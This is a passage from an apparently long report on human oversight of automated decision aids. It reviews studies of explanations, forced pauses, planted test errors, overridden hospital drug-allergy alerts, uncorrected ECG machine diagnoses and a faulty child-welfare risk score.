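On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other evidence, and no rule tied their decisions to the score. This is reassuring about the effect of arbitrary scores, but it doesn't show how often officers catch wrong ones, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. The result would also have been the same if officers had ignored all scores, including useful ones.

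The experiment also didn't test a display of uncertainty, since officers saw one score and no sign that another model disagreed. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did, giving about 200 participants AI advice with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. When the advice was wrong, participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.76 out of 7 with the uncertainty explanation and 5.70 with none. Across all the advice, neither confidence nor self-reported reliance differed significantly between the groups. Participants were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low, but explaining the uncertainty had no measurable additional effect. These measures are self-reported, and people may rely on advice more or less than they realise.

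Vaguer warnings can produce general distrust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. Specific confidence scores seem more promising, because in another study it cites, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Scores help only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. In a third study, the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance more than the AI's stated confidence. A diner who has eaten 200 dishes labeled "no nuts" without a reaction may pay little attention when the app reports that it is only 70% sure of the next one.

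### Explanations

An explanation might help users notice a mistake they would miss in a bare answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the output.

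| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists who followed it when right | Radiologists who followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation.

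Part of the gain over the single diagnosis must therefore come from something else. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it didn't, and the radiologists accepted its right answers somewhat more often when the reasoning was included. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. It did have a significant advantage in a separate analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The reasoning may well help radiologists use good advice, but these results offer little evidence that it raises the catch rate.

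The ranked list looks harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes radiologists think the list is complete, so they stop looking for other diagnoses. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list but only four with the reasoning, and some of the extra errors may have been especially easy to believe. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. Still, the gap between the two formats is so large that designers should hesitate before adding a list of plausible alternatives as a safety feature.

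Other research gives little reason to expect explanations to help people catch errors by default. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One of the studies in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more incorrect advice.

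Explanations seem to help people catch wrong answers when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites an experiment in which showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, and showing all of it reduced reliance further.

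By this standard, "no nuts visible in the photo" is a poor explanation because the diner can't check it any more easily than the label "no nuts" itself. "No nuts in the restaurant's ingredient list (tap to read)" is better because she can read the list herself, though that won't help if the list is wrong.

### Judging first and forced pauses

People often accept an answer before they have thought about the question. Cognitive forcing is a way to interrupt that habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

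*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of presenting AI advice about food. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, which they could then revise. Others had to wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image, and others had to click a button if they wanted its advice.

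Participants in the three forcing designs followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than those who saw the advice immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced the problem most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the forcing designs also made participants rely less on correct suggestions, so at least part of the effect was distrust of suggestions in general.

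Newer tests on medical decisions have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of showing an AI's recommendations to 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the recommendation before listening to each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

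In the last ten recordings, every recommendation was wrong and only two answers were possible, so each right answer meant that a participant had caught an error. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first caught 65% of the errors, and those who judged first caught 52%. The 13-point gap is uncertain, because the spread of scores that Schlicker and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that judging first helps.

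The unaided accuracy of participants who judged first stayed roughly level throughout, but their confidence in their own judgment fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves when they disagreed with the AI. For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different sound as a further clue that the system had broken down. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

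A first judgment therefore protects people only if they are prepared to stand by it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered puzzles, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched to the AI's 82% of the time if their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time if it was highest. The sample was small and the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, but the pattern fits the physicians' behaviour.

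Extra time can also make people either less or more likely to follow an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one study in which people who saw a wrong prediction at the start moved away from it more often when they had longer to think. In another, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more likely to adopt it. Extra time may therefore lead people to give up a correct answer.

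Judging a case before seeing the tool's advice takes time even when the advice is good, and it may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Judging first is best suited to work in which people can reach a firm judgment of their own and the tool's errors are serious enough to justify the delay.

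### Planting errors at work

Participants in a study by Schlicker and colleagues mostly failed to notice that a tool's accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero, so an employer can't count on staff to report such a decline. A manager can directly measure how many errors staff catch by slipping seeded test cases, which have known answers, into the normal workload. Airports do this with security screeners, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Evans and colleagues similarly added mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work.

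Suppose an employee of a restaurant chain checks 200 allergen labels a day before they go onto menus. If one label in 100 is a planted error, she sees two a day and 50 in five working weeks, and checking them takes 1% of her time. If she catches 35 of the 50, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank her against a colleague who catches 38.

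The manager should also count how many correct labels the employee changes. Otherwise, an employee who marks every dish as dangerous will get a perfect score.

Planted errors can improve the catch rate as well as measure it. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, extra trials with feedback helped people find rare targets. If one real label in 215 is wrong, adding one planted error per 100 labels makes errors about three times as common, which may keep the employee alert. Her measured catch rate may therefore be higher than it would be if the planting stopped.

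Known cases can test software too. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate automated judges are and which mistakes they share. For a traffic-light label, a test could run 50 dishes with confirmed hidden nuts through all three raters and count how many all three miss.

Regular testing would also show whether a remedy keeps working. The physicians with the traffic light assessed only six cases, and they may stop noticing the light after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose giving some staff the tool throughout, some not at all, and the rest for periods that start and end at different times. In the sixth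 month, for example, a hospital could compare physicians who have had the light from the start with others seeing it for the first time. If the new users catch more planted errors, the long-term users have probably stopped paying attention to the light.

Planting errors is dangerous when someone might act on them. A fake "nut-free" label must never reach a live menu, so the method suits staff who review labels before publication. An app could give diners practice questions about imaginary meals, but it can't safely test them with planted errors while they are choosing dinner.

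### A shopper with ten seconds and a phone

None of these experiments tested people with allergies buying food, so any advice for a shopper who spends ten seconds on each product is inference. A 30-second wait is too long for her, and so are GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, which averaged 189 words and would take about 45 seconds to read at a normal pace. Asking her to judge the product before seeing the AI's answer would make sense if she had read the ingredients. But if she had only glanced at the front of the packet, she would be guessing, and people who are guessing tend to switch to the AI's answer.

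She might use her ten seconds better by looking at the ingredient list. The app could show an enlarged photo of the whole list beside its result, so that she can check it faster than by finding the small print on the packet. It should not show only the ingredients it has recognised as allergens, because the cashew would not appear if the app had missed it. If it can't read the list, it could withhold the green result and tell her to turn the packet over.

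A signal like the traffic light could also work if it compared different sources. An app might check the text on the packet against a database entry for the same barcode and, when they disagree, show a warning that a user could take in within a second. Agreement would be less informative, because the database entry may come from a photo of the same packet.

The app could limit these interruptions to results that label a product safe. Interrupting the shopper at every product would probably teach her to tap through without reading. If she buys 40 items and ten are new to her, checking only those ten for ten seconds each would add less than two minutes to her trip. The app would then have to repeat the check when a product's recipe changes, but it may not detect the change.

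The app should also let the shopper remain unsure. In the three studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who saw AI advice, much of it wrong, replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident in them. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Small payments for accuracy did not weaken the effect of the advice. A shopper with a severe allergy has far more at stake and may be more careful. But if a green result replaces her "I don't know", she loses her reason to check the packet.

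## Hospital records of overridden alerts and uncorrected machine readings

Hospitals have years of records on how doctors respond to automated labels in daily use. Prescribing software has warned doctors about drug allergies since the 1990s and logged their responses. Computers also interpret heart recordings, and researchers have reviewed old recordings to see which of the software's mistakes doctors corrected. Doctors override most allergy warnings, including some that they should heed, but they accept many wrong diagnoses from the heart software.

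### How a drug-allergy alert comes about

Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, describe how allergy alerts work at two Boston hospitals. When a patient arrives, staff must record any allergies or state that there are none. Each time a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with that list. If the list includes codeine, an order for codeine is a definite match, and an order for oxycodone, a related opioid, is a probable match. An alert then shows the allergen, the type of match and the patient's earlier reaction, if known. The doctor either cancels the order or overrides the alert, and can pick a reason from a menu or type one.

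Drug allergy alerts are unreliable when the patient's allergy list is incomplete or wrong. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 articles and found that hospitals often keep poor lists. In one hospital, staff had only partly completed 114 of 117 allergy boxes. Staff also record ordinary side effects, such as nausea, as allergies. An empty entry is ambiguous, as is an empty allergen field in a food database.

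Corrections to a patient's allergy list don't always last. Légat and colleagues describe a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy although a skin test had come back negative. Of 55 who returned to the hospital within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without good reason.

### Opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals

Opioids set off more allergy alerts than any other class of drug at the Boston hospitals studied by Topaz and colleagues. The paper's abstract gives a total of 342,338 opioid alerts from 2004 to 2013, but its results section gives 355,179. Prescribers overrode 88.8% of the alerts in the larger total, and the rate reached 89.7% in 2013. Earlier studies of all drug-allergy alerts at one of the hospitals found override rates of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002.

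The type of match affected prescribers' decisions much more than the severity of the recorded reaction:

| Recorded reaction | Alerts overridden, same drug | Alerts overridden, related drug |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially life-threatening | 69.9% of 3,969 | 90.0% of 33,119 |
| Other | 75.0% of 33,246 | 91.2% of 208,296 |
| Unknown | 73.9% of 8,836 | 90.6% of 67,713 |

The top left figure shows that prescribers went ahead 2,775 times with the same opioid that the record linked to a potentially life-threatening reaction. This was not necessarily reckless. The researchers inferred severity from recorded symptoms, without allergy tests, and counted shortness of breath as potentially life-threatening. But opioids can slow breathing in people who are not allergic to them, and true allergic reactions to opioids are rare.

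Prescribers gave no reason for 45% of the overrides. For another 29%, they reported that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If so, the allergy list needed correcting, but hospital doctors told the researchers they were reluctant to change it because they saw that as the job of the patient's primary care physician. Such an override lets the patient get her painkiller but leaves the wrong entry in place to trigger another alert.

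### Why a high override rate can be right

If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, a doctor who never makes a mistake will override 95% of them. Researchers therefore ask reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, whether each override was appropriate. The reviewers first agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience, and then read the patient's chart. They might accept an override of an allergy alert if the chart shows that the patient has taken the drug safely before. In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but they could still agree on a wrong judgment if the chart they both read left out a past reaction.

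In a review, Poly and colleagues report that doctors overrode 46% to 95% of drug-allergy alerts, and that reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. The 63.4% figure is doubtful because the lowest appropriateness rate for drug-allergy alerts alone in the review's table of studies is 83%. The table lists 63.4% only as the override rate in a study that did not report appropriateness.

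A newer study did find rates that low. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts of all types at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample and approved 23 of 37 overrides of drug-allergy alerts (62%) and 16 of 37 overrides of a separate type, "new drug allergy" (43%).

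Even a high appropriateness rate can conceal many wrongly dismissed warnings. Suppose that doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and that reviewers approve 90% of the overrides. In the other 90 cases, the doctors should have heeded the warning. They did heed 100 alerts, so at most 190 of the 1,000 deserved to be heeded, and the doctors dismissed at least 90 of those, or 47%. In general, if *o* is the override rate and *a* the share of overrides that were appropriate, then:

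share of sound warnings dismissed ≥ *o*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*o*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *o*)]

This share is close to *f* in the earlier model, the share of true warnings that users wrongly loosen. The table applies the formula to drug-allergy alerts in three of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed and in the Riyadh hospitals:

| Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Sound warnings dismissed, at least |
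|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients | 83.0% | 96.5% | 15% |
| Outpatients | 77.4% | 92.0% | 22% |
| Intensive care | 83.6% | 83.4% | 46% |
| Riyadh hospitals | 91.3% | 62.2% | 80% |

Reviewers examined only 37 overrides, so the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 85%. Reviewers in different hospitals may also have applied different standards. Still, the intensive care doctors made an appropriate decision in more than 80% of overrides and dismissed nearly half or more of the warnings they should have heeded.

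The Riyadh software also warned about egg allergies. Doctors overrode 145 of 226 egg alerts, mostly for children's vaccines and for fat emulsions in intravenous feeding. The pharmacists reviewed 40 of the overridden alerts. All 40 had appeared when the software's rules required, but the doctors had been right to override 38 of them.

### Drugs that the patient had already taken

Reviewing charts is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of false alerts that a computer could find. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, checked whether patients had already received the drug that set off the alert. Their hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, produced 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 per affected patient, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% involved the same drug as the recorded allergen.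 In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is more prudent because the higher one includes the 18% of alerts in which the patient had received the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy, and for some of these patients that dose may have caused the allergic reaction.

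Even 52% may be too high, because the researchers assumed that patients who received a drug had tolerated it. A chart may omit a mild or delayed reaction, and some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who tolerated them before. Masud and colleagues propose searching the records for other signs of a reaction, such as an order for antihistamines after the dose. The method would be riskier for restaurant food, because recipes change.

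Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts for drugs that the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. With over 100,000 alerts, some of these differences are statistically significant, but they are far too small to suggest that prescribers were weighing each case. The rates don't support the researchers' suspicion that most prescribers knew their patients had tolerated the drug. Some physicians said that they expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option.

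The reasons prescribers gave for overriding alerts also did little to correct the records. They chose "Allergy information not correct" only 469 times in about 100,000 overrides, although the researchers estimated that at least half the alerts were probably false.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to an alert as they see it repeatedly. Conditions at the hospitals in Riyadh seem very likely to cause it. The software issued 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Four-fifths of all alerts warned that the patient was already receiving the same drug, and these were often triggered for trivial reasons. For example, a doctor who wants to give nine milligrams of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, which can set off several duplicate warnings. Doctors saw about 290 duplicate-drug alerts for each drug-allergy alert. Of the reasons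 they typed for overriding alerts, 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors less responsive to other types. This would be especially harmful in Riyadh, where overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were mostly appropriate but overrides of allergy alerts often weren't.

However, rising override rates are weak evidence of fatigue. At the Boston hospitals, doctors may have overridden more alerts because more of the alerts were false. Topaz and colleagues know of no major change to the software, but the yearly number of opioid alerts grew from 10,500 to 55,048, and some of that growth may have come from repeat prescriptions for patients who were doing well. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*, the odds of an override were about 18 times as high for renewals as for new prescriptions.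 Overriding an alert is sensible if the patient already takes the drug without trouble, but in a log it looks the same as an override caused by fatigue.

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to track alerts they know are true and see whether doctors dismiss more of them after a run of false ones. The closest evidence in these records is the comparison between definite and probable matches. Boston's prescribers overrode about three-quarters of the alerts for the same drug and nine-tenths of those for a related one, so they were still paying some attention to the alert's content. In Alabama the rates were 98.7% and 99.0%, which looks more like habit, although the Alabama hospital uses different software and the study covers all drugs, not just opioids.

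### Harm after an override

Few studies have followed patients after an override. In *Characteristics and consequences of drug allergy alert overrides* (2004), Hsieh, Kuperman and colleagues reviewed the charts of 320 patients whose doctors had overridden an allergy alert in 2002. The drug harmed 19 patients (6%), nine of them seriously. The researchers considered none of these events preventable, because each override had been clinically justifiable.

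That conclusion depends on what "preventable" means. The 19 patients would probably have avoided these reactions if their doctors had followed the alerts, although another drug might have harmed them or worked less well. A doctor may reasonably accept a small risk of a rash to treat a serious infection, and she can watch the patient for a reaction.

Other studies are too small or too indirect to settle how dangerous overrides are. The primary care study found three adverse drug events among patients whose doctors overrode an alert and none among those whose doctors heeded it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, summarises a later study in intensive care, which found that about four in five overrides were appropriate and that inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with potential or definite adverse drug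 events.

The sixfold difference is partly circular, because a "potential" event is one that could have happened, and reviewers are likely to call an override inappropriate when it could have hurt the patient. Definite injuries would be better evidence, but they are uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events in their sample. These events were more likely when the override was a mistake.

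These studies also leave out the reactions that alerts prevented. Légat and colleagues found little evidence on prevention, and it was mixed. Allergy-related prescribing errors fell from 833 to 109 after one group of hospitals introduced a new computer system, but two other comparisons of electronic and paper systems found no significant difference for drug allergies.

### A second signature for severe allergies

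If doctors dismiss true warnings because they appear among many false ones, a hospital could use a different kind of warning for the most dangerous cases. The health service of Saudi Arabia's National Guard did this after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert and a patient was harmed. Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, describe the change, which went live in 2023 after a pilot.

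The new block appears only when the ordered drug has the same ingredient as the recorded allergen and the record also lists a severe reaction, such as anaphylaxis, low blood pressure or a blistering rash. The block is a hard stop for the first prescriber, who must either cancel the order or send it to a second prescriber to approve or reject. If the second prescriber approves, the software automatically orders an anaphylaxis kit in case the patient reacts.

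The team voted to leave related drugs out of the block. They reasoned that few patients allergic to penicillin also react to cephalosporins, a related group of antibiotics, and that blocking whole groups of painkillers could lead doctors to prescribe opioids. As a result, a dangerous order for a related drug brings up only the ordinary alert. The block also fails if staff never recorded the severe reaction, or if they described it in words not on the list.

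Abu Esba and colleagues do not report how many severe alerts doctors overrode before or after the change, or whether the change caused delays or workarounds. They planned two years of monitoring, including counts of cancelled orders and of the second prescriber's approvals and rejections. A pharmacist and an allergist would judge whether the decisions were appropriate. Their review is essential because a 95% approval rate could mean either that the first prescribers were nearly always right or that the second prescribers were approving orders without checking them.

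The Boston figures give a rough idea of how often such a block would appear. About one in 90 opioid alerts (3,969 of 355,179) involved the same drug and a potentially life-threatening reaction. Prescribers overrode 2,775 of these in ten years, so a rule like the Saudi one would have required fewer than 300 second signatures a year for opioids across two large hospitals. That seems rare enough for doctors to take notice, although the Saudi list of severe symptoms is longer and would catch more cases.

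Delay is the main danger, particularly at night, when a second prescriber may be hard to find. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases with the block, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

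Doctors may also find ways around a block. If the software lets them edit the allergy list, a doctor in a hurry could delete "anaphylaxis" and place the order again. This would be worse than an ordinary override because it would also remove the warning for every later prescriber. The monitoring that Abu Esba and colleagues describe might not reveal these edits, so a hospital that introduces a block should also count how often staff downgrade a severe allergy shortly before ordering the drug.

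Alerts that users cannot override are still unusual. In a review that Abu Esba and colleagues cite, 13 of 14 hospital allergy-alert systems let the user override every alert.

### Wrong heart diagnoses that physicians accepted

Physicians correct too few errors in machine readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most modern ECG machines suggest a diagnosis, which a physician is supposed to confirm or correct. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A wrong diagnosis that no one corrects can therefore lead to months of risky treatment.

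Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reexamined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong about 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

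Counted by patient, the catch rate is 76%, higher than in most of the planted-error experiments. But the missed errors could be hard to undo. Bogun and colleagues found that 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. A normal ECG the following month would not disprove that diagnosis, because the rhythm is expected to be normal between episodes.

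Physicians in Swedish primary care caught fewer errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) checked ECGs from 988 patients at 31 health centres. The computer had diagnosed each patient with atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and was wrong in 89 cases (9%). Of the 77 of these cases with a physician's own interpretation on record, physicians had corrected the error in 41 (53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 64%) and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed on record.

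Physicians' experience seems to explain the lower correction rate in the Swedish study better than the software's accuracy does. The Swedish software was wrong half as often as the software Bogun and colleagues studied, and research on rare targets suggests that fewer errors could make each one harder to notice. But Lindow and colleagues cite another hospital study in which the computer was also wrong 9% of the time, and physicians there corrected 85% of the errors. The diagnosis was also corrected in all nine Swedish cases in which a cardiologist gave an opinion. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians corrected only 32 of the other 68 errors themselves, or 47%.

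Some of the mistakes left visible evidence on the recording, which made them much easier to see than others. In one Swedish case, the computer apparently mistook movements of the patient's left leg for atrial flutter. The false waves were missing from the trace that compares only the two arms, so a physician who looked at that trace could have caught the error.

Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without a computer's suggested diagnosis. Seeing the diagnosis raised their accuracy from 53% to 68% when it was right and lowered it from 57% to 48% when it was wrong. The computer caused only part of the failure, because residents who didn't see its wrong diagnoses still misread 43% of those ECGs. On these figures, the software improves average accuracy unless it is wrong more than about 60% of the time, so removing it would be a poor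 remedy.

Lindow and colleagues instead propose a second check before the dangerous treatment. All Swedish patients who start anticoagulants already go to a special service, where physicians skilled in reading ECGs could review the recording. Like the Saudi second signature, this would concentrate effort on the few cases where a mistake could do the most harm. It would also be a more independent check, because an expert reading the recording wouldn't have to rely on the computer's label or the first physician's opinion.

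Doctors have some reason to trust the heart software more than the allergy software. In Sweden, the computer's diagnosis was right 91% of the time, whereas most drug-allergy alerts seem to be false. Overriding an allergy alert is also easier than correcting an ECG diagnosis. It takes a click and lets the doctor carry on with the prescription she wanted, while correcting the diagnosis means studying the recording and defending a different conclusion. A green "no nuts" label is like the ECG diagnosis because it is usually right and accepting it is the easiest way for the diner to get the meal she wants.

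### Errors that nobody noticed

All the ECG errors counted so far were false alarms. The software can also label a dangerous rhythm normal, which is the equivalent of a false safe label. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, says this happens less often but can have serious consequences. Task force members had seen several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the computer had reported a normal rhythm. In one example, the computer missed clear signs of atrial fibrillation in a 71-year-old man's ECG at a routine check-up, and staff told him to come back in a year.

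Neither Bogun and colleagues nor Lindow and colleagues could have found him, because they examined only ECGs on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm. Another 12,023 patients had ECGs at the Swedish health centres during the same six months, and the researchers did not reread their recordings. If the computer had missed atrial fibrillation in just one in 200 of them, that would be 60 people, more than the 36 whose false alarms went uncorrected. (The one in 200 is invented.)

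Allergy alert logs also miss cases when the patient's allergy list is incomplete. Légat and colleagues describe a cancer ward where 82% of drug charts had an allergy entry, and only 69% of those entries agreed with the patient's medical notes. A doctor who orders penicillin for a patient with an unrecorded penicillin allergy sees no alert, so the case never appears in the log.

Every accepted alert also looks like a success in the logs. Prescribers in Alabama accepted 1,074 alerts in 2023, and some of those were probably false too. A patient whose doctor follows a false penicillin warning may get a less effective or more toxic antibiotic.

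Hospitals could look for these hidden errors by having experts reread a random sample of ECGs that the computer labeled normal, and by asking a sample of patients about their allergies again. Both would take a lot of work because the errors are rare. If the computer missed a problem in one of every 200 ECGs it labeled normal, a cardiologist would have to reread 600 of them to find about three misses.

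## Records of staff who may overrule a score

Hospital alert logs don't include cases wrongly labeled safe, but a software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how staff respond to such errors. The fault made the county's child-welfare tool show some scores that were too low and others that were too high, and the researchers could later calculate the correct ones. Staff seem to have made up for many of the errors. Court studies are less encouraging. In one American city, 90% of bail judges did worse than the risk tool when they overruled it.

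### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, software also gave the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that the county would remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the score for removal reached 18, the software marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case.

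The fault was in the software's live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some facts. A family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones on the screen. The fault created a natural experiment, because two families could show the same score when one should have scored higher. A screener who followed only the score would have treated both families alike.

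Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They also overrode 34% of all "mandatory" flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. Among cases scored below the mandatory group, they showed little sign of adjusting for scores that were too high.

Screeners could do this because the fault affected only the software's copy of the data. They heard the caller's account and could open the county records themselves, where the family's history was still correct. Their choices also held up later. In the 11-to-15 group, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. (This comparison covers only families that the screeners chose to investigate.)

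In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the recalculated score, regardless of what later happened to the child. The study doesn't show whether screeners catch correctly calculated scores that are bad predictions. Missing data are easier to catch than bad predictions because the screener can look up the data. Similarly, a shopper holding a product can read its ingredient list and notice that an app skipped a line.

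Screeners may also have avoided errors without noticing them. A screener who ignored the score and read the records would still investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, because their histories were more worrying. After the tool arrived, screeners investigated 71% of the families that deserved a "mandatory" flag, up from 58%. The rate was about the same whether the displayed score was high or far too low. If the displayed scores had caused the increase, the rate for families with low displayed scores should have stayed near 58%. Perhaps too few scores were badly wrong to reveal a difference, or perhaps the tool made screeners read every record more carefully. Screeners apparently did not discover the fault itself, and the researchers think they might have if the software had displayed the data behind each score.

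### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny data can't show whether the tool made children safer. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score that predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. The score summarised the family's past records but did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard. The team was free to ignore the score.

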